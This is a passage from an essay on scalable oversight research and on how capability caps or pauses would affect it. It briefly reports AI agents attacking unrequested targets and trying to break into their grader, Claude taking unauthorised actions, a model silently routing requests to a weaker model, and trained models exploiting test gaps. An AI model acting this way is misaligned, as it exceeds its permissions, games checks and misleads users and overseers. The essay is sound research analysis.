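Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors "small but critical". Some were in the questions, and others were in the grading. The first public example contained a meaningless formula that apparently nobody had reported before *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed it out, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a fault in the program that graded one problem. When Epoch regraded old attempts, it found that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved that problem.

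After the June revision, scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest tier. By September, about three months after the correction, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the new model and described the tier as saturated.

The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is best. Oversight experiments are more fragile, because human overseers may make the same mistakes as the humans who wrote the key. Suppose a weak supervisor really gets 60 questions out of 100 right, its student 75 and the strong ceiling 90. The student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. Now suppose the key is wrong on ten questions where the supervisor makes the same mistake and both stronger models are right. The measured scores become 70, 65 and 80, which gives:

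PGR = (65 − 70) / (80 − 70) = −0.5

When the answer key contains the same errors as the supervisor, a method that successfully corrects those errors looks harmful. If the key's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, they would mostly shrink the differences between scores.

Epoch's repair of the benchmark was itself an example of scalable oversight. AI did much of the searching for errors, and people then judged specific complaints, which is easier than rereading every problem. The risk is that reviewers who find a problem difficult may accept a model's argument for changing the answer key, and models' scores would then rise because the key had been changed to match their answers. The published totals can't rule this out, though several of the known errors were plain enough for anyone to confirm.

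The answer key also has to be kept from the model. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch withheld some solutions but no problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, Epoch also withheld some problems, and the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found neither difference statistically significant, so these results don't show that access inflated the scores.

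### Hundreds of proofs and too few readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, produced largely by a model it hadn't released. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

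Some of the 700 AI mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

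OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

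Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, have been withdrawn or revised. That isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the rest a competent person has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or fixable but that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the majority that have no Lean proof.

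Mathematicians who tried reading the manuscripts had mixed experiences. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

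The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about some of the results, and it called at least one of the high-profile ones "a serious hallucination". This is close to the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle, in which a weaker judge assesses a stronger model's argument. Without an independent check, the verdict can't count as a success or a failure of oversight, because the judge may have found a real error or failed to follow a valid proof.

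Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Oversight researchers could use the failed attempts too, since they need wrong proofs as well as right ones to test an overseer.

For a smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and took responsibility for the correctness of the results. The October release was too large for them to do this by the date OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI says it will keep adding Lean proofs, so outsiders may be able to measure the errors better later.

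### Proofs that a computer can check

A Lean proof is the strongest remaining source of ground truth, because the checking works just as well however far the model is ahead of the people using it. Its weak point is the formal statement, which someone has to confirm means what the mathematicians intended. Suppose someone means to prove a fact about all numbers above 10 but accidentally adds the condition that they are also below 5. No such numbers exist, so the theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the proof doesn't establish the intended fact.

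Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that relies on this method. It consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the AI must prove or disprove in Lean. An existing project had already formalised 50 of the statements, and Epoch had AI formalise the other 18. Epoch's staff reviewed these but say they aren't Lean experts and errors may remain.

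Translating a proof into Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem nobody had yet added to Lean's library. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and four other models solved none. These results may understate what the models can do, because a model that found a correct argument but exhausted its budget while formalising it would score zero. Looser trials with bigger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

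Most of what people want from AI, such as a medical leaflet that isn't misleading, can't be stated as a theorem in Lean.

### Programs that test the answer

Executable tests apply to a wider range of tasks. A researcher can run a program to see whether it works, or measure how much faster it has become. Epoch also collects unsolved mathematics problems for which a program can check any proposed solution, so answers are easy to grade even if no expert can solve the problems.

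Tests check only the cases that someone thought to include. A sorting program could pass a hundred tests and still fail on a list with a repeated number. The models that Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained in 2024 learned to exploit such gaps, and a more capable model would presumably be better at exploiting them.

It's also easy to misjudge whether a task is beyond the experts. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The answers could have been correct, but the gap between the model and human mathematicians was much smaller than it seemed.

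### Mistakes and answers known in advance

Researchers can plant errors themselves, so that they know where the errors are. The critique experiments of 2022 and 2024 used this method, and it would suit the October manuscripts. A researcher could take a result with a Lean proof, reverse a sign in the ordinary text, and test whether an overseer helped by a critic finds the change. The researcher would only need to understand the argument well enough to confirm that the change broke it.

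But people can plant only errors they can think of. A reversed sign is an ordinary mistake, whereas the errors that matter most may be ones that a capable model makes, or hides, in reasoning nobody has seen before. Success at catching planted errors would therefore be weaker evidence of success at catching natural ones.

Researchers can instead choose problems that their writers have already solved. For First Proof, a challenge launched in 2026, mathematicians contributed ten such research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was still hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI initially thought one attempt was correct, but experts then judged it incorrect, though at least five of the ten were probably correct.

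The problem writer's own solution isn't enough to check a model's answer, because the model may take another route. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that First Proof's reviewers found some correct AI proofs that differed significantly from the human ones, and other correct proofs that were strange or clunky. A reviewer who knows that a theorem is true still has to check whether a new proof of it is sound. Problems with short numerical answers avoid this difficulty, but a model can then get full marks with bad reasoning.

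Some problems are far easier to make than to solve. Anyone with a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers, publish the product and keep the primes as the answer key. The key would be correct even if no expert could factor the product. But few questions about law, medicine or engineering can be built backwards from the answer like this.

### More time, or waiting to find out

Experts who are slower than a model may still be able to check its answers given enough time. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Epoch AI's newsletter recommends using such established practices in other fields, for instance by submitting AI work to law reviews or scientific conferences.

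Having experts check every answer would take too long. If one mathematician needed a week for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 14 years. A panel could instead check a random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong. But extra time helps only with arguments that the experts can eventually follow, and a panel can agree on a wrong answer. The mathematicians who vetted FrontierMath had expertise and time, and they still left errors in two-fifths of the problems.

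Other answers can be checked against later events. A researcher can record an overseer's verdict on a forecast or a proposed drug and compare it with what happens, so no expert has to be better than the model. But one outcome is weak evidence, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. The outcomes may also take years, by which time the model will be obsolete. And some actions do harm before anyone learns that approving them was a mistake.

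### When answers are harder to get than capable models

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could use existing exam questions with an answer key and pay people at least $20 an hour to work on them. The hard part was finding tasks on which a model performed well enough to be worth consulting. More capable models have since made such tasks easier to find, and allowed Elasky and colleagues to test debate across a real skill gap in 2026.

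Past some point, however, more capable models make further experiments harder to run. Experts reliably outperform them on fewer questions, and the models expose errors in existing answer keys. They also produce convincing work faster than people can grade it. A shortage of trusted answers then limits the research more than the models' capabilities do.

Once models outperform the experts, researchers can continue these experiments with tasks that a computer can check, but this changes what they are studying. Most such tasks come from mathematics and programming, where an overseer can often demand a proof or a failing test. Someone judging an AI's advice about a merger has no comparable check, so a method that succeeds on checkable tasks may fail on those where people would need it most.

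## What would a cap on AI capability do to this research?

A capability cap would slow the loss of trusted answers, because experts would stay ahead of models on more tasks for longer. It would also keep researchers from testing stronger debaters, critics and students, and stronger models in these roles have overturned earlier findings. Which effect matters more depends on what the cap forbids, and people use the word "pause" for very different rules.

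### Five kinds of cap

| Cap | What it forbids | Experiments it would stop | Experiments that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | New training runs above a set amount of calculation | Tests with larger debaters and students than exist now | Nearly everything that uses existing models |
| Freeze at today's level | Any model more capable than today's best, however developers make it | The same tests, and perhaps training the best models to argue or criticise better | Experiments that use the best models as they are, or train weaker ones |
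| Rollback | Use of models above some past level | Repeats of recent experiments whose models are above the line | Work with older or smaller models |
| Pause on use | Running the strongest models for a time | Anything in which those models argue, advise or learn | Work with the previous generation |
| Restricted access | Use by people outside the company | Independent checks of the company's results | The company's own experiments, and outside work on open models |

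Unlike a freeze on what models can do, a limit on the compute used to create them would allow models to keep improving as developers learned to get more from the same compute. Most oversight experiments could also continue, since they adapt existing models, which usually takes far less compute than creating new ones.

A cap on capability would affect this field because some oversight research makes models more capable. When OpenAI trained a model to find bugs in 2024, the model improved about as much as it would have with 30 times the pre-training compute. Whoever enforced a cap would have to decide whether a better critic counts as a more capable model.

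How much a rollback would harm this research depends on the capability level it returns to. If models went back to the level of 2024, no one could repeat the 2026 debates with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Opus 4.6 as debaters, which are among the most encouraging results so far from experiments with a skill gap. Researchers could still repeat those debates after a rollback to the level of early 2026.

Restricted access hinders weak-to-strong experiments most, because they require retraining the model. Outsiders can run debate and sandwiching experiments by sending text to a company's model, but they may not know which model is answering. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. If this happened during a debate experiment, the researcher would attribute the results to the wrong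 model. Anthropic became more open about the practice in response to user complaints.

One of the critics, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the opposite restriction. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Outside oversight researchers could then still use the strongest models as debaters, and the leading company would advance more slowly.

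### What a tenfold cut would remove

The models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute. A compute cap shortens such a span from the top:

orders of magnitude lost = log₁₀(largest model's compute / cap)

A cap at a tenth of the largest model would reduce the widest possible ratio between student and supervisor from ten million to one million, or from seven orders of magnitude to six. A cap at half the largest model would remove only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

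Losing one order of magnitude out of seven removes only the most informative comparisons. Eight models, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before, would form 28 pairs of a weaker supervisor and a stronger student. Without the largest model, 21 of those pairs would remain, but only three of the six that are at least five orders of magnitude apart. The researcher would also lose every pair with the largest student, and in OpenAI's experiments it was with the largest students that the confidence loss helped.

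Adding an even smaller supervisor would restore the full span, but the span would no longer serve its original purpose, because students already learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors on chess puzzles.

The loss can also be measured in time. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the compute used for the largest models once grew tenfold a year. At that rate, a cap at a tenth of the largest model's compute would set researchers back one year. At fourfold a year, it would set them back about 20 months.

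Belrose (2023) points out in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a limit on training doesn't stop chips from getting cheaper. Existing models become stronger when people can afford to let them draft many ideas, compare them and check their own work. Debate researchers already do a version of this with best-of-32 sampling. According to Belrose, the amount of computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued for ten years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power, enough to choose from 512 arguments instead of 32.

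Debaters could still improve under a compute limit, though probably less than they would with a new generation of models, because choosing among more drafts can't produce an argument that the model is unable to write.

### If models had stopped earlier

Past results give some idea of what this research would lose under a cap. The table lists six points at which models might have stopped improving and compares the findings before and after each.

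| Models stop at | Findings up to then | Later findings | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-3 (2020) | Debate helped when search programs revealed pixels to a judge | Language models could argue well enough to help people | Almost everything about the experiments |
| A 52-billion-parameter assistant (2022) | People using the model beat its own best score by about ten points | By 2026, people added roughly nothing to a model well ahead of them | Participants, tasks, and whether people could question the model |
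| GPT-4 (2023) | Debate did no better than consultancy with GPT-4 | Debate clearly beat consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 | Prompts, sampling and format |
| Students smaller than GPT-4 (2023) | The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training | It helped greatly with the largest students | Nothing, since both results come from one study |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Debate helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden from the judge | It helped three of five pairings in 2026 | Judges, tasks and format |
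| Students with 4 billion parameters (2026) | A method found by AI agents recovered most of the performance gap | It made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4 | The training system |

The confidence loss is the clearest evidence that this research needs large models, because the researchers tested the same method on student models of different sizes. If capability had been capped just below GPT-4, they would probably have abandoned the method.

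The failure of GPT-4's debates in 2023 is a weaker example, because an older version of GPT-4 did well in Khan and colleagues' first pilot. If capability had been capped at that level, researchers could probably have reached the same result by trying again. But they might have taken the first failure as final and given up on debate, thinking it needed a model they weren't allowed to build.

The change between 2024 and 2026 is harder to interpret because the model judges improved along with the debaters. A freeze in 2024 would have held back both. People could still have served as judges, but nobody knows how well they would have done on those tasks.

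A cap can also hide failures. Someone with only the 2022 sandwiching results might conclude that people working with a model reliably outperform it. Researchers restricted to small models would have seen mostly the good results on chess puzzles, and the method the AI agents found in 2026 would look like a great success.

The comparison is unfair to caps in one respect, because it shows what people knew when models first reached each level. Under a real cap, they would have had years to learn more from the same models. The second attempt at debate with GPT-4 is an example of what they might have found.

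### Experiments that need only a relative gap

A cap at today's level would hardly affect much of the field. EleutherAI showed that a model with half a billion parameters can supervise one with eight billion, and both would be legal under almost any proposal. Experimenters could still hide stories from judges and plant flaws in simple overseers, and mathematical work on debate protocols doesn't require a model.

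Researchers could even widen the largest useful gap under a cap, by finding methods that weaker overseers can use.

These designs can't replace a capable model when the method itself needs one. How much research a cap would prevent therefore depends on how capable a model each method needs. Plain weak-to-strong training works on language tasks with models of eight billion parameters. Debates about a hidden story worked with GPT-4. Debates with nothing hidden have given large gains only with models from around 2026. These are the weakest models with which anyone has reported a clear benefit, but even weaker ones might be good enough with better prompts or training.

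### The case for working with the strongest models

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, partly to explain why a company worried about AI would build it. The document says that methods such as debate "can only work on large models", so researchers can't explore them properly on small ones. It adds that some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

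The results since then partly support the claim about debate. But many models that people can now download are stronger than the large models of March 2023, so the argument supports keeping capability above a minimum that a freeze in 2026 would comfortably meet. It is a much stronger argument against a deep rollback than against a freeze at the current level.

Anthropic also acknowledged the opposite risk, that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that if alignment proves nearly impossible, the right response might be to halt AI progress while people concentrate on safety research. So even this defence of frontier research doesn't rule out a cap. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the argument, because it makes its money from the models it argues for building.

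Belrose argues more generally that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to observe a model's behaviour, find what is wrong and try a correction. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought people could already align quite well, so they would have had few important failures to study.

Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Belrose's main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has said its own research programme from that period failed.

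Scalable oversight fits this history only partly. Debate and the problem of obfuscated arguments both came out of work without language models, and researchers still design protocols around them. But theoretical work in those years answered few of the good questions it raised, and nobody could tell whether debate would help a real judge supervise a real model until such models existed.

Belrose also argues that alignment and capability are almost inseparable, so research on one can't flourish while a law holds back the other. This applies especially strongly to this field, because weak-to-strong training is explicitly an attempt to get more ability out of a model from poor labels. If a pause required government approval for safety research that might also improve capabilities, as Belrose predicts, most weak-to-strong experiments would need that approval.

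The end of a pause could be dangerous too. Developers could at once use all the hardware that had become cheaper during the pause, and the next models might be far ahead of any that researchers had tested their methods on. After ten years, the 16-fold improvement in hardware would by itself allow a jump of about 1.2 orders of magnitude in compute at the same cost. Belrose prefers gradual progress, with people using well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones, much like the bootstrapping that helped on chess puzzles. A government could also require developers to take small steps after a pause, but Belrose doubts that politicians would lift one so carefully.

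### The case that today's models are enough for now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, agrees with Belrose about the past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that mattered. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are different, and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

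The comparison with bacteria is too harsh for oversight research. GPT-4 and its close relatives produced useful debates, misleading consultants and the weak-to-strong results that people still build on. But Amodei's point about the present is hard to dispute. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. Belrose's worry that a pause would leave researchers with models that were already well behaved no longer applies.

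Current models also outperform most of the people who might oversee them, at least on many of the tasks researchers use. GPT-5-mini beat ordinary people by 19 points across a wide range of questions, and mathematicians are struggling to read the proofs that OpenAI's unreleased model wrote. A freeze would leave a skill gap between models and most overseers, and in parts of mathematics between models and experts, but researchers couldn't test a method across a wider gap than today's.

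Researchers haven't come close to running all the experiments that existing models allow. The main test of stronger debaters with human judges is still one small experiment from 2024. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried only one of their agents' methods on a large model. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for their 2026 debates, but by November Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. None of these gaps in the evidence is due to a lack of stronger models.

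This lag suggests that a cap at today's level would do this research little harm in the first year or two. The harm could grow once researchers had run the obvious experiments and wanted to test whether the results held for the next generation of models.

### Would a cap buy useful time?

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if people used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and more thorough testing among his proposed uses for it.

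Slower progress would help experiments with human participants the most, because they take so long that the models used as debaters may be out of date before anyone publishes the results. If a cap stopped models from overtaking experts in new subjects, a benchmark and answer key that took a year to write and check would also remain useful for longer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

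Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

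Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would notice if he were wrong. Oversight research is one of the few sources of evidence on whether AI can be built safely, and so far it doesn't justify much confidence, because overseers accept many wrong answers even with help.

Whether a cap helps this research is disputed, and the answer depends on how far results carry over from one level of capability to the next. The confidence loss shows the risk of stopping and extrapolating, since the trend among small students didn't predict what would happen with large ones. Under a cap, nobody could check such a prediction. Without one, researchers can check it only after someone has built the stronger model, and if the oversight method then fails, they can't reliably supervise that model. People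 who expect such a failure to be harmless and easy to notice have good reason to keep building, while those who expect it to be disastrous or invisible would rather accept a cap and the uncertainty that comes with it.

### What the companies paused in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers joined calls for slower development by publishing an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

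The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't propose a particular cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a specified level of capability, which would make it a cap that rises over time.

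Axios reported in 2026 that Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company moved its pretraining researchers to safeguard and security work, and about 150 product engineers to teams responsible for security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet security goals before its members could return to their old jobs.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said it did this for safety and security work, at a "real competitive cost". But such a pause can also interrupt safety work. Testing whether a judge can supervise OpenAI's strongest model is a kind of evaluation, so the pause, if interpreted strictly, would have stopped such a test unless the company made an exception. The article doesn't mention one.

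Anthropic's measures of 30 November make it much clearer how safety research is treated. The company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of earlier transfers from teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning.

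Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during those days if the company has found it safe for internal use. For oversight research inside Anthropic, this is close to the opposite of a cap, since oversight researchers can use the newest model while capability researchers wait.

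Fourteen days is enough time to run a large set of debates with model judges, but hardly enough to recruit and train human judges. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough for a modest experiment with people.

Lifland has used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay AI progress. The figures are medians, and he stresses that the ones for the longer wait are very uncertain.

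| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both estimates assume that developers apply the waiting period throughout a stretch of rapid progress. Postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the delay is slightly too low. All of these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, let alone the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

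Researchers outside Anthropic may get worse access to its models. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also now runs its most sensitive models on computers that few people can reach. These precautions make theft and misuse harder, but they also leave independent oversight researchers with older models than the company's own staff use.

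### Proposals for formal limits

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is the closest any company has come to capping the capability gap that this research studies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, to be relaxed as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. OpenAI would also require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, starting with how well they can monitor their models.

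Under such a cap, oversight experiments would help determine how far AI could progress. Evidence that people can supervise a model much more capable than they are would be a reason to raise the limit. Companies would therefore have a commercial interest in positive results, so the choice of tasks and overseers would need independent scrutiny.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Developers can calculate perplexity for any text without anyone judging an answer, so it avoids the shortage of trusted answers. But it doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of a particular overseer on a particular task. In the 2026 debates, general capability was a poor guide to which judges would benefit.

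*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, would limit compute instead, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training run are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so new models could use only about a twentieth as much. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe, so for existing models the treaty is much milder than a rollback.

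The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to verify. Judging debates between existing models seems unlikely to do either. Weak-to-strong training is a harder case, because a method that helps people supervise a more capable model may also help developers train one.

### Deciding what counts as safety research

An exemption for safety research is clear only if it defines which projects qualify. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, complains that the company decides for itself which projects count as safety work during the 14-day wait, and that outsiders can't confirm when a training run was due to start or did start. Anthropic's answer is to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees so they can check whether it follows its own rules. It has begun to do this, but Mowshowitz says companies haven't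 granted all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

An evaluator could find it hard to decide whether to exempt a project like the AI agents' search for better weak-to-strong methods. The project was meant to speed up oversight research, which is a good reason to exempt it. But the agents were inventing methods to train AI models, which is the kind of work a waiting period is supposed to delay.
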